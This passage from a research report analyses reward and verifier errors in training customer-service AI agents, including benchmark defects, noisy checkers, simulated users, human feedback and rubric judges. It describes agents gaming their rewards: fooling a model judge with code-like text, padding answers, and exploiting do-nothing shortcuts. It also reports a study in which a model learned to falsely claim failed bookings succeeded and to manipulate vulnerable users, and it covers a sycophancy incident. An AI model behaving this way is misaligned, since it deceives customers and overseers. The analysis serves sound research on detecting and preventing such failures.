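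The researchers built these sequences to trigger the defect, so the number doesn't show how often an agent would trigger it. None of the original reference solutions triggers it. An agent in training tries many more sequences than the reference solutions contain, but nobody has counted how many of the agent's sequences trigger the defect.

The clearest case is MedAgentBench, which tests agents on simulated medical records. When an agent submits a change, the software returns a success message, although no record changes. The designers chose this simplification and documented it in their paper, but the agent is not told. The grader accepts the success message as evidence, so it measures whether the agent sent the right request, not whether a patient's record was updated.

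### Which faults have been repaired

Developers have corrected or removed many faulty tasks. *SABER* introduced τ-Bench Verified, which corrects annotation errors and clarifies rules in both original domains. Princeton HAL's cleaner version omits the 24 faulty airline tasks, leaving 26. Terminal-Bench 2.1 repairs the faulty tasks found in the audit, and its instructions now include the requirement about the database file.

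In τ³-bench, Barres and colleagues changed the customers' instructions or the expected actions in 29 of the 50 airline tasks, including all seven that Cao identified, but left the business rules as they were. Two of the tasks depend on the same unclear clause about cabin upgrades, and as a result of the changes, the agent is now supposed to use the workaround in one and refuse in the other. Cao argues that one clarifying sentence in the rules would have settled both tasks and any future task that depends on the clause.

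The version of τ²-bench that Bellibatlu and colleagues examined for their September 2026 paper still had both tool defects. The do-nothing shortcut also remains in at least one τ³-bench task, in which Emma Kim asks to cancel a reservation.

### Constant error rates slow learning

The effect on training is simplest when errors are random. Let FP be the chance that the checker passes a failed rollout, and FN the chance that it fails a successful one. If both are the same whatever the agent does, then

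$$\text{observed success} = \text{FP} + (1 - \text{FP} - \text{FN}) \times \text{true success}$$

The earlier formula for fatal user errors is the special case where FP is 0 and FN is e.

Suppose the checker passes 5% of failed conversations (FP) and rejects 15% of successful ones (FN). An agent that questions the customer carefully and truly succeeds 90% of the time has an observed success rate of 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 77%. One that guesses and truly succeeds 70% of the time has an observed rate of 61%. The gap shrinks from 20 points to 16, so learning the difference equally reliably takes about twice as many rollouts. The agent still learns to ask, because GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, which cancels the constant FP and leaves the difference in true success multiplied by 1 − FP − FN. If the two error rates add up to 100%, the reward contains no information about success, and if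 they add up to more, failures earn more reward on average than successes.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of such errors, mostly on mathematics and programming. Some models tolerate a lot of noise. In one experiment, a Qwen model trained with rewards reversed on 40% of the questions still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% without errors. A Llama model collapsed when 30% were reversed, although the formula predicts only slower learning. Reversing rewards for single answers did more harm than reversing them for whole groups, and lowered scores by 3 to 4.7 points at an error rate of 10%.

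The formula therefore describes the average direction of learning and doesn't guarantee that a particular training run will stay stable. It also doesn't describe most of the faults above. A wrong target causes systematic rather than random errors, because it always fails the correct outcome and passes one particular wrong outcome.

### Why filtering leaves wrong targets in place

Gao and colleagues filter out groups of attempts that all receive the same reward, which removes impossible tasks, such as one that requires a flight on a past date.

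If the target is wrong but the agent can reach it, training can teach the agent the mistake. Suppose the customer wants the silver lamp, but the task mistakenly has the black lamp as its target. In a group of eight rollouts, six order the silver lamp and two order the black one. The rewards are mixed, so the filter keeps the group. The six correct rollouts get an advantage of −0.58 and the two wrong ones get +1.73. If only one rollout had ordered the black lamp, its advantage would have been +2.65, so training reinforces each wrong order most strongly while such orders are still rare. Once the agent nearly always orders the black lamp, the rewards become uniform and the filter removes the group, but by then the agent has learned the mistake.

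Filtering can even give faulty tasks more influence. Suppose a training set has 100 tasks, and the agent passes 95 of them 98% of the time each. In the other five, the instruction is ambiguous and the simulated user's random choice decides the result, so the agent passes half the time whatever it does. With eight rollouts per task, about 14 of the 95 sound tasks and nearly all five ambiguous ones produce a mix of passes and failures. The ambiguous tasks make up 5% of the training set but about a quarter of the groups that remain after filtering.

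SynthAPI requires that an agent has solved each task at least once. This doesn't reliably remove wrong targets, because the agent may sometimes make a mistake that matches the wrong target.

### Errors that the agent can learn to cause

An agent can exploit a checker when the chance of a false positive depends on what the agent does. For example, a checker for the lamp exchange might test only whether an exchange request exists. An agent that compares the lamps carefully might choose the right one in 90% of conversations and run out of turns in the rest. An agent that immediately orders any lamp might choose correctly only a third of the time but create a request in 98% of conversations. The checker would give the careless agent a higher average reward, and collecting more rollouts would estimate that difference more precisely without correcting it.

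The agent must also produce the rewarded mistake often enough to learn from it. Gupta and Joshi describe arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues in which a deliberately faulty checker also accepted wrong answers containing a certain trigger word. With one trigger word, the share of correct answers ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under an accurate checker. With another, it levelled off at 64.3%. The model did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time, because doing so offered too little advantage over answering correctly.

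Froger and colleagues saw an agent discover such an error by itself when they used Gaia2's verifier as a reward in search tasks. In these tasks, the only write is the agent's final message, which a model judge compares with the reference answer. The agent learned to fill its messages with increasingly complex text that looked like code, until the judge could no longer evaluate them properly and passed wrong answers. The researchers added a check of the message's general style, identical for every task, which stopped the exploitation in later experiments.

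They report no figures for how often the exploit worked, but the case shows why a verifier's accuracy on a fixed set of runs is limited evidence that it will work as a training reward. This verifier had passed 95% of the successful labelled runs and almost none of the failed ones. But training steers an agent towards outputs that a fixed set may not contain.

Checking programs that don't use a model as a judge can also be exploited. Gupta and Joshi cite a test of 13 leading models on tool-use tasks scored by scripts, in which the models exploited the scoring in 0% to 22.3% of cases.

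### How the starting behaviour affects the outcome

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analyse when rewards rise while correct behaviour becomes rarer. They assume a fixed checker that accepts every correct answer but also some wrong ones. Let q be the share of wrong answers among those it accepts. In a simple simulated task, they started training with three values of q:

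| Wrong answers among those accepted at the start | What happened to the share of correct answers |
|---|---|
| 10% | rose |
| 30% | rose, then fell |
| 50% | fell throughout |

The reward rose in all three cases, so a developer who watched only the reward couldn't have told them apart.

The mathematics explains why the starting share matters. Sort the answers into correct ones (G), wrong ones that the checker accepts (H) and rejected ones (N). For each group, let s be the direction in which a small change to the model's parameters most increases the logarithm of that group's probability. The share q grows exactly when

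$$(s_H - s_G)\cdot(s_G - s_N) + q\,\lVert s_H - s_G\rVert^2 > 0$$

The second term can't be negative, and it increases with q if the directions stay the same. Wrong answers that are already common among the accepted ones therefore tend to become more common. The first term can strengthen or weaken this tendency. It is positive if learning to prefer correct answers over rejected ones also makes the exploit more likely. In the lamp example, an agent might learn that calling the exchange tool is better than giving up, and the careless approach involves the earliest call. The percentages in the table are therefore not thresholds for other tasks.

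Moya and colleagues also prove that no method can identify which accepted answers are wrong from the training record alone, which contains the prompts, answers, rewards and model parameters. The record would be exactly the same if every accepted answer were correct. More logging doesn't help, so finding the errors requires checking accepted answers independently.

In one experiment, a small language model had to replace a sequence of digits, but the checker looked only at the last two. Each prompt included a hint that was wrong except for those two digits. After GRPO training, the checker accepted 99.4% of the answers, but only 2.2% were correct. When the researchers audited a random quarter of the accepted answers and used the results to correct the updates, 95.2% were correct. Auditing all the accepted answers raised this to 97.2%.

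This is a strong result for partial audits, but the conditions were favourable. There was one obvious exploit, which a random sample finds at once, whereas an agent that damages one database in a thousand would be much harder to catch. The audits were also always right. The proof that the correction works assumes that the audits cover every wrongly accepted answer, so it does not guarantee the success seen with a quarter of them.

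### Seven deliberately weakened checkers

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) compares different kinds of checker error in a setting where software can compute the true score exactly. A 4-billion-parameter model explains why a set of access rules allows or blocks an action, and has to name the facts that determined the decision. The researchers weakened the exact checker in seven ways, trained the model against the weakened versions and recorded the true score throughout.

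Before training, they also measured how often each checker would prefer the worse of two explanations. These are some of the results, starting from a true score of 0.73:

| What the checker rewards | Prefers the worse explanation (%) | True score after training |
|---|---|---|
| the exact score | 0 | 0.84 to 0.91 |
| the exact score, but with similar facts treated as the same | 3 | 0.81 to 0.84 |
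| naming the relevant facts, with no penalty for extra ones | 13 | 0.69 |
| naming enough facts to imply the decision | 21 | 0.67 |
| only stating the right decision | 50 | 0.71 |

The model exploited the two checkers that ignored extra facts by padding its explanations, in one case naming eight facts when only three mattered. These checkers gave scores of 0.94 and 0.97. With the checker that scored only the decision, the model almost always stated the right decision, so the rewards in a group were identical and the model learned nothing from 137 of the 150 training steps. Random checker errors weakened the learning signal. Treating similar facts as the same did little harm because the checker still usually ranked better explanations higher.

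A customer-service agent could do something similar to the padding by making unrequested changes, which checks such as τ²-bench's status assertions ignore. It would learn to do this only if the extra changes increased its reward. Padding increased the reward in this experiment because naming more facts made the agent more likely to include the right ones. Similarly, an agent unsure which of two orders to change could increase its reward by changing both.

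The measurement before training predicted the kind of failure only when combined with whether the checker tended to score too high and how often its rewards were all the same. It didn't predict the amount of damage. Training with the checker that rewarded sufficient facts lowered the true score in all ten replications, clearly so in seven, but the size of the drop varied. The experiment used short explanations rather than conversations or databases, so the kinds of failure are more likely to carry over to dialogue agents than the numbers are.

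### Defences and their evidence

A do-nothing agent is the easiest test to run because it needs no language model. Zhu and colleagues found that one passes 38% of airline tasks. They also recommend testing with agents that list every possible answer or make trivial changes. When they applied their full checklist to CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can attack vulnerable websites, repairing the scoring reduced the overestimate of success by 33 percentage points. One sign of trouble was that agents passed a certain kind of attack every time, because of a shortcut through the test network.

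SynthAPI's rule that the starting database must fail the check discards every task that a do-nothing agent would pass. In customer service, this would remove all tasks in which refusal is correct, and the agent would never practise refusing. It would be better to keep these tasks and add a condition that a do-nothing agent can't meet, such as looking up the reservation and telling the customer that it can't be cancelled.

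A developer can also test the checker on outcomes whose correct verdict is known. Froger and colleagues did this with Gaia2's verifier by altering the reference actions in ways that should or shouldn't change the result. Such tests find only the errors their designer thought of, and the code-like messages that fooled the model judge appeared only in training. The contract tests by Bellibatlu and colleagues have a similar limit. When the researchers deliberately inserted defects into tools, their software missed most of them, usually because no trial call triggered the defect. Reading the source code had already revealed six of the seven confirmed tool defects.

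Language models can help with this reading. In *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models compare each task's instructions, reference solution, scoring program and software environment. This revealed 12 defects in a scientific programming benchmark that experts had reviewed several times, and the benchmark's creators confirmed all 12. In one task, the instructions asked for chemical formulas in a standard notation, but the scoring program checked for drug names. A group of five models also identified 83.3% of the problems that human experts had found in 50 biology tasks, for less than $15. The method excludes open-ended conversational agents. It could still compare a retail task's private instruction with its target state, but nobody has measured how well it would work.

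Human auditors are slower but can find errors that nobody anticipated. Vaghasiya and colleagues needed 89 hours for their 496 runs, or about 11 minutes per run. At that rate, a sample of 100 rollouts takes about 18 hours, which is practical at intervals during training but not for every batch. The sample has to include rollouts that the checker passed, not just the failures people often start with, because only a passed rollout can be a false positive. Sampling also has to continue as the agent changes. Gupta and Joshi report that one model-based verifier correctly rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a strong one.

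Checks for unwanted side effects address the padding problem. Zhu and colleagues recommend that a state comparison include data that should stay the same as well as data that should change, as a comparison of whole databases does. The experiment with weakened checkers offers some evidence that this works in training. The model went from naming about five facts to about four when trained with the exact score, which penalises irrelevant facts, and from about six to more than seven when trained with the checker that ignored extra facts. No comparable experiment has trained agents on a customer database with and without a check on unrelated records.

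## What a state check misses, and rewards from people, judges and checklists

Even a faultless checker scores only what reaches the database. Customers also care about things the database doesn't record, such as how many questions they had to answer and whether they trust the agent. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) replaced τ-bench's simulated user with 451 people and compared a checker's scores with their opinions.

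### 451 people in the customer's place

The researchers recruited adults in the United States through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in studies. Each participant read a task's private instruction, played the customer in a chat with an agent based on GPT-5.2, typed a stop command when the task seemed finished, and answered a survey. Three groups of participants each covered all 165 tasks, and τ-bench's own program scored the resulting 495 conversations. The researchers also had 31 language models play the same customers with the same agent.

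People wrote shorter messages than the models and were less polite. The table shows how many of the customer's messages had each feature:

| Feature of the message | People (%) | GPT-4o as the customer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| three words or fewer | 29.0 | 1.0 |
| polite expression such as "please" or "thanks" | 15.3 | 49.0 |
| expression of uncertainty | 7.3 | 14.6 |
| change of approach, such as "let's try my email instead" | 8.4 | 19.1 |

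In one task, a customer named Daiki Johnson wants to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name and zip code, the person playing him typed only "Daiki Johnson 80273", and later couldn't say which order it was. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, answered in full sentences, asked for the refund to go to PayPal and thanked the agent. The person took eight turns and GPT-4o took three.

Zhou and colleagues combine such differences into an index from 0 to 100. If M is the simulator's value on some feature and H is the value for people, the score for that feature is

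$$\frac{2\min(M, H)}{M + H} \times 100$$

Short messages made up 1.0% of GPT-4o's messages and 29.0% of people's, which gives a score of 2 × 1 / 30 × 100, or about 7. The index averages four groups of these scores with two other scores, which measure how closely the simulator matches people in the agent's success rate and in the survey ratings. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, reached 76.0, while separate groups of people compared with one another reached 92.7. More capable models did not reliably score higher. On 50 tasks, the researchers prompted GPT-5-mini to withhold information, push back and sound less certain. Its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6, partly because it then sounded uncertain twice as often as people did.

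The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people and in up to 77.8% with simulators. Its success rate was higher with most of the general-purpose models than with people. *MIMESIS* reports the same 63.6% for people, so it probably reuses these conversations and isn't independent evidence.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that simulated users create an "easy mode" for agents. That is likely, but some of the 14-point gap could come from people making fatal user errors by departing from their instructions. The agent also had lower success rates with four models fine-tuned to imitate users than with people, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to the models following instructions poorly. They don't offer this explanation for people. A GPT-5 judge removed conversations in which participants played the role badly, but it checked for reasonable effort, and one wrong field is enough to change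 the score. Real customers have no instructions to depart from, so these failures are weak evidence of how the agent would perform in a company.

The study also tests leniency directly, which the research on simulated verdicts did not do. GPT-5.1 answered the survey for the same conversations that people had rated. It rated the agent's human-likeness higher than people did by 55% of the scale, and its overall performance higher by 18%, or about 0.7 points on a scale from 1 to 5. It was slightly stricter than people about whether the task had succeeded.

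This generosity may matter less for training than it appears to from the numbers, because GRPO cancels a bonus that every rollout receives. The model needs to rank several attempts at one task in the same order as people would, and differences between average ratings can't show whether it does.

### Why people and the checker disagreed

Of the conversations that the checker scored 0, participants considered 70.6% successful. Of those it scored 1, they considered 33% unsuccessful or only partly successful, so they were no more likely to report success when the checker passed a conversation. If 63.6% of the 495 conversations scored 1, the checker failed about 127 that participants considered successful and passed about 104 that they considered not fully successful. Together, these disagreements make up 47% of all conversations.

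The checker is probably right in some of these disagreements. Participants had the customer's instruction, but judging the outcome also requires the business rules and the target state. Someone who receives a refund that the rules forbid has good reason to report success. Someone playing Mei Kovacs could accept the black lamp, as the simulated user did, and never notice that it was no dimmer than the old one. The chat window showed some of the agent's tool activity, which real customers don't see, but participants would have had to interpret it themselves.

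The survey also had an answer for when the agent refused a request because of a rule and clearly explained why. That answer begins with "No", so the 33% may include some of these refusals. The checker passed 81% of the conversations given this answer. In those cases the participant and the checker may both be right, because the customer didn't get what they wanted and the agent wasn't allowed to provide it.

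Other disagreements point to problems with the checker. The study used the original τ-bench tasks, many of which have known faults, and the checker also fails agents that give the right information in the wrong format.

The three experts in Vaghasiya and colleagues' study disagreed with the official verdict on 18.5% of runs, far fewer than the participants' 47%. The benchmarks and agents were different, but the gap suggests that many of the participants' disagreements came from what they couldn't see rather than from wrong scores. Someone with the rules, the instruction and the database would have to review the roughly 231 disputed conversations to settle this. The participant study also used only one agent, with three human conversations per task, so its percentages could change with another agent.

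Survey participants rated efficiency, human-likeness and overall performance almost identically whether the conversation had scored 0 or 1. These ratings are harder to dismiss, since even a perfect checker would not measure most of these qualities.

### Approval as a reward

Only customers can say whether an explanation was clear or whether they would use the agent again. Their feedback is hard to use in reinforcement learning because GRPO needs several attempts at the same task, and a real customer makes each request once. Paid participants could repeat tasks, but they would be slow. At the pace of Vaghasiya and colleagues' experts, rating the 512,000 practice conversations in LOGIGEN's training run would take 94,000 hours, or about 45 years of full-time work for one person.

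Companies with many users can instead collect the feedback users give anyway, but few users give any. *Building Task Bots with Self-learning for Enhanced Adaptability, Extensibility, and Factuality* (2025) describes this reluctance as a significant obstacle to improving such systems. *WildReward* (2026) used a language model to classify 10,000 follow-up messages from conversations with chatbots. About 82% contained no explicit feedback and 17% were negative, so only about 1% were positive.

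Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, used an even rarer signal: the hearts that users of Meta's chatbot give to about 0.1% of replies. The researchers trained a model to predict hearts and used its predictions as a reward, which let them score replies that no user had reacted to. The training set had a million examples, of which 100,000 had hearts. If no examples were repeated, collecting that many hearts would take about 100 million replies.

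Across ten versions of the chatbot, the predictions correlated at 0.95 with how often users gave hearts. Han and colleagues then trained new versions with three rewards, for helpfulness, safety and predicted hearts. Users gave 9.7% more hearts when the hearts reward had a small weight, and 28% more when it had a larger one. But the larger weight also lowered the helpfulness score further, and they warn that a model trained too hard on this reward repeats endings such as "Bye! Sending Love!" to attract hearts. The correlation of 0.95 came from versions that had not been trained to earn hearts, so it couldn't reveal this problem.

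OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. Among other changes, the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward, which had kept flattery in check. Automated tests looked good, and a small group of users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway and began withdrawing it three days later. The case shows that a test based on users' approval can miss a fault that users enjoy, but it doesn't show how much the ratings contributed, because several changes came at once.

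Rewarding approval is a particular problem in customer service, where agents often should refuse requests. Han and colleagues found that their model sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals, and filtering the training data barely helped. *WildReward* also found that some users gave negative feedback when a chatbot correctly refused a sensitive request. In airline tasks where the agent should refuse, a reward based on satisfaction could teach it to grant the request.

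Feedback can also come too early. A customer may thank the agent, then discover at the airport that there is no booking. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) built this situation into a training experiment in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. A simulated user asks for a ticket, and the agent's booking tool returns an error that the user can't see. If the agent mentions the error, the user tends to give negative feedback. After repeated training on the simulated users' ratings, Llama-3-8B-Instruct learned to report that the booking had succeeded, carry on as if nothing had happened, or talk the user out of the trip, for instance by mentioning the weather in New York.

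This is close to the test missing from the research on simulated verdicts. The ratings improved even though the bookings didn't exist, so the agent had learned to please the simulated user without doing the task. But the simulated users were unusually easy to fool, because Williams and colleagues designed the situations to reward deception.

In another of their experiments, users asked for emotional support, and only some of them would reward the agent for encouraging harmful behaviour. Even when such users were 2% of the total, the agent learned to recognise them from their background and gave harmful encouragement mainly to them. It behaved normally with everyone else, so an average over all users would hardly show the problem. Adding safety examples to the training data reduced the harmful encouragement only a little. Using a language model to filter out bad conversations worked somewhat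 better, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

A database check would remove the reward for lying about a booking. But it wouldn't teach the agent to be honest, because an honest agent and a lying one leave the database in the same state. GRPO can distinguish them only if the reward also depends on what the agent told the customer.

### Learning from what people write

Unlike a rating, a customer's next message often shows what was wrong. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) analysed WildChat, a collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT. They found that 26.5% of users' messages repeated an earlier request with a correction, a clarification or some other feedback, while only 1.25% expressed praise.

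The researchers had a language model rewrite the unsatisfactory reply using the user's next message. They discarded any rewrite that a separate scoring model rated below the original, and trained the model to prefer the remaining rewrites to the originals. On four reasoning tests, a version of this method raised average accuracy from 26.5% to 31.8%. In that experiment, simulated users gave the feedback by pointing out which step of a solution was wrong.

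"No, I wanted a dimmer one" is more useful to a customer-service agent than a thumbs-down. But Mei Kovacs's order allows only one exchange, so a complaint about the black lamp would come too late for her, even if it improved the agent for later customers. The experiments by Jin and colleagues don't include tools or a company database.

Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*, trained an agent at T-Tech on human support staff's past conversations about a referral programme, which pays customers for inviting friends. The agent's tools only read data, so there is no final state to compare. Copying the staff's replies is risky because staff can rely on records that the agent can't open, and an agent that imitated those replies would learn to state facts it had no way of knowing. A language model divided 2,760 replies into 8,680 factual claims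 and could fully verify only 74.8% of them from the sources available to the agent.

The researchers therefore used only the verified claims as targets. Leaving out a small bonus for consulting the right documents and several penalties, the reward is

$$R = p\,(0.3 + 0.7\,c)$$

where p measures how much of the agent's answer its retrieved evidence supports, and c measures how many of the verified staff claims the answer covers, adjusted for whether it addresses the customer's need. An answer that is fully supported but covers none of the staff's claims earns 0.3. One that covers all of them but is only half supported earns 0.5.

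It is necessary to reward both coverage and support. When the researchers rewarded only coverage, a model judge found unsupported statements or other violations in 76.7% of the agent's written answers. When they rewarded only support, the rate fell to 24.8%, but the agent addressed the customer's need in 61.8% of cases instead of 86.8%.

In a randomised test with real customers, the final agent closed 80.8% of conversations without a human operator, compared with 63.3% for the company's existing scripted bot. The share of customers who came back within 48 hours fell from 34.1% to 28.9%, which makes it less likely that the agent was ending conversations without solving the problem.

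Most of this improvement did not depend on reinforcement learning. In an earlier trial, an agent trained only with SFT closed 82.2% of conversations, and the GRPO agent closed 84.4%. Reinforcement learning had a clearer benefit for accuracy. Experts found critical errors in 3.1% of the SFT agent's reviewed conversations and 0.9% of the GRPO agent's.

The same trial included a version with an extra reward for answers that resembled the staff's standard replies. A model judge preferred this version's answers in 74.2% of the comparisons that didn't end in a tie, yet the version closed only 78.6% of conversations. The judge had been calibrated against human preferences, so even a judge whose preferences match people's may not predict which agent does the job better.

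### Checklists instead of a target state

*CM2* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2026) replaces the target state with a checklist for each turn. GPT-5 reads existing conversations written by language models and turns what the agent should have done into yes-or-no questions. In one conversation, a van costs more than the customer's target of $500, and one question is whether the agent suggests a cheaper alternative instead of going ahead with a social media caption. Each question has a weight, a precise condition for passing, and a list of other questions that must be satisfied first. Writing the checklists costs about 10 cents per conversation, or roughly $800 for the 8,000 conversations used in reinforcement learning.

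During training, a smaller language model answers the questions. The reward is the weighted share of satisfied questions, averaged over the turns:

$$R = \frac{1}{L} \sum_{t=1}^{L} \sum_{c} w_{t,c}\, s_{t,c}$$

Here L is the number of turns in the rollout, w is the weight of a question, and s is 1 if the agent satisfied the question and 0 otherwise. The weights in each turn add up to 1.

The formula may score a rollout that fails early above one that finishes the task. Some questions are mandatory, and the rollout ends if the agent fails one of them. Taken literally, the formula then averages only the turns that took place. A rollout that scores 1 on the first turn and 0.5 on the second, then ends, gets 0.75, which is more than a rollout that finishes the task with 0.7 on each of four turns. Counting the missing turns as zero would fix this.

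The method needs neither a working database nor a simulated user. The customer's messages come from the original conversation, and a language model invents the result of any tool call that isn't in it. Because the messages are fixed, the customer can't react to what the agent says, so if the agent asks a sensible question that wasn't in the original, it won't get an answer.

Starting from an 8-billion-parameter model, checklist training improved on the better of two SFT agents in each test:

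| Test | SFT (%) | Checklist training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench | 18.6 | 26.8 |
| BFCL-V4, conversations with several turns | 26.8 | 36.5 |
| ToolSandbox | 56.2 | 68.2 |

The agent's score on τ²-Bench was low before training, and even afterward it was below that of a reasoning model of the same size without this training, which reached 32.0%. Zhang and colleagues then trained that reasoning model on 5,000 conversations that used the benchmark's own retail and airline tools. SFT brought it to 32.8% and checklist training to 41.4%. LOGIGEN's agent of the same size averaged 71.8% with a state checker, but it had different training data and was tested with a different simulated customer. Nobody has compared the two kinds of reward on the same tasks.

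Zhang and colleagues also tried giving each turn or each step its own advantage. The reward rose faster at first but collapsed sooner than when the whole rollout shared one advantage. They attribute this to errors from the judge and the simulated tools, which average out better over a whole rollout. A detailed checklist can therefore be useful even if the agent receives only one combined score.

### A final state inferred by a model

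In *Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward* (2026), Chuang, Kulkarni and colleagues at PayPal keep the idea of a final state but remove the database. They point out that a realistic software environment can take a lot of work to build, as AppWorld did with about 100,000 lines of code and 14 months of work. Each scenario describes the customer's goal, the initial facts and the expected final state. Language models simulate the customer and the tools. Another model reads the conversation and tool calls so far and writes down what the database would now contain. A judge then compares the last of these descriptions with the expected state.

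Chuang and colleagues report that the judge agrees with people more than 90% of the time, but agreement was lower on the most important question, whether the agent had completed the goal. Two experts and the judge labelled 50 conversations. Agreement was 82.7% on that question and 94.7% on whether the simulated customer or tools had made something up. The paper describes these figures as the share of conversations on which all three agreed, but neither percentage is possible with 50 conversations. Both could be averages over the three pairs of raters. If so, all three agreed about the goal in only 37 of the 50.

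The choice of judge model also affects the score. When Gemini 2.5 Pro replaced the original judge, GPT-5's success rate fell from 85.8% to 75.8%. Training a 30-billion-parameter agent to imitate GPT-5's successful conversations helped under both judges, raising its success rate from 65.6% to 77.3% under the original and from 53.8% to 71.9% under Gemini. When the agent learned from its own successful conversations instead, it reached only 67.1%.

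Chuang and colleagues used the judge only to select examples for fine-tuning, not as a reward in reinforcement learning, where an agent would have far more opportunity to find the judge's mistakes. The simulated tools might also report success for an action that real software would block, and the inferred state would then include that action.

### Leaving one question to the judge

*Controllable and Verifiable Tool-Use Data Synthesis for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses exact checks wherever possible. Its system, COVERT, starts with simple tool-use tasks whose correct call and answer are known, and makes them harder in six ways. Four of these leave the answer unchanged: adding misleading tools, rephrasing the request, changing the format of a tool's output, and surrounding the result with irrelevant text. For these four, a program can still compare the agent's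 call and answer with the originals.

The other two changes alter what the agent should do. A tool may return an error, or the request may lack a necessary detail or be unrelated to the tools. In these cases, a model judge answers one narrow question, such as whether the agent admitted that the tool had failed. The booking experiment lacked this check, which distinguishes an honest report from a false one when neither agent has changed the database.

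Training raised a 14-billion-parameter model's score from 56.5% to 59.9% on BFCL v3, a test of tool calling, and from 53.0% to 59.3% on ACEBench, a similar test. A 7-billion-parameter model improved from 36.5% to 50.7% on the ACEBench category that includes imperfect instructions and tool outputs. Neither model improved on conversations with several turns, so the method hasn't yet been shown to help with the kind of task a dialogue agent faces. Xu and colleagues also haven't measured how often their judge, itself a 7-billion-parameter model, agrees with people.

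### Satisfying the checklist and getting worse

Breaking a judgement into small questions makes a model judge more consistent, but an agent can still learn to exploit it. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues studied this with medical and scientific questions in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Each question came with a rubric, a weighted list of criteria for a good answer. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO, using either a weak or a strong judge to apply the rubric. A panel of three leading models then checked which of the awarded criteria the answers really met.

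With the weak judge, the reward kept rising after the panel's score levelled off. At each checkpoint, the researchers looked at the criteria the judge had just begun to mark as met. The share of these that all three panel members rejected grew from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, this share stayed between 15% and 28% and did not grow.

Both judges made the same kinds of mistake in similar proportions. They accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion, gave credit for something the answer only implied, or accepted a related point in place of the required one. In customer service, a judge might credit an agent with getting an explicit yes because the customer sounded keen.

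A better judge solved only part of the problem. After medical training with the strong judge, the panel preferred the trained model's answers for 85.8% of questions when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answers for 78.4% when it did not. The trained model's answers were more complete but longer, less relevant and less accurate.

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics caused this. About 90% of their weight rewarded an answer for containing something, and under 9% depended on whether it was correct or avoided something undesirable. It is easier to list the facts a good answer should mention than all the ways an answer can go wrong. The researchers didn't test this explanation by changing the weights, and the panel consisted of language models, whose judgments may be biased by length. But Stoianov and colleagues saw the same effect when they rewarded coverage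 alone, and padding also increased the reward in the experiment with deliberately weakened checkers.

One remedy is to penalize errors that people have seen the agent make. Stoianov and colleagues had support specialists review 674 of their agent's answers, then wrote 14 checks based on the mistakes found, such as confusing the inviting customer with the invited friend. They kept the ten that applied often to the agent and significantly less often to human staff. Using these as penalties, together with one for failing to address the customer's need, reduced the share of flagged answers from 12.3% to 8.1%. The agent also addressed the customer's need in 70.5% of cases, up from 60.5%. New mistakes may appear as the agent changes, so the reviews have to continue.

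### Comparing the four kinds of reward

The table compares a checker with the three alternatives. The costs are for the reward alone and exclude the practice conversations, which every method needs.

| Reward | Information it uses | Typical error | How an agent can exploit it | Where it is affordable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checker | the final database and sometimes required text in the agent's messages | rejects a valid alternative, or follows a wrong target | reaches a wrong state that the check accepts, or does nothing when the right answer is a refusal | practice tasks with working tools and a known outcome; almost free to run once built |
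| Simulated user's verdict | the conversation and the private instruction, but not the database | believes false reports and rates the experience too generously | claims success, hides errors or asks in ways that please one particular model | any task that a language model can play, at the cost of another model call |
| Human feedback | the customer's own experience, including effort, clarity and trust | misses hidden mistakes and penalises correct refusals; most customers give none | flatters, makes forbidden concessions or conceals failures | small studies, or services with millions of users; too slow for every practice conversation |
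| Checklist with a model judge | whatever its questions cover in the messages and tool calls | accepts partial or implied compliance, and ignores faults that nobody listed | adds whatever the questions reward, even if the answer becomes worse | tasks without an exact target; about 10 cents per conversation to write, plus the judge's calls |
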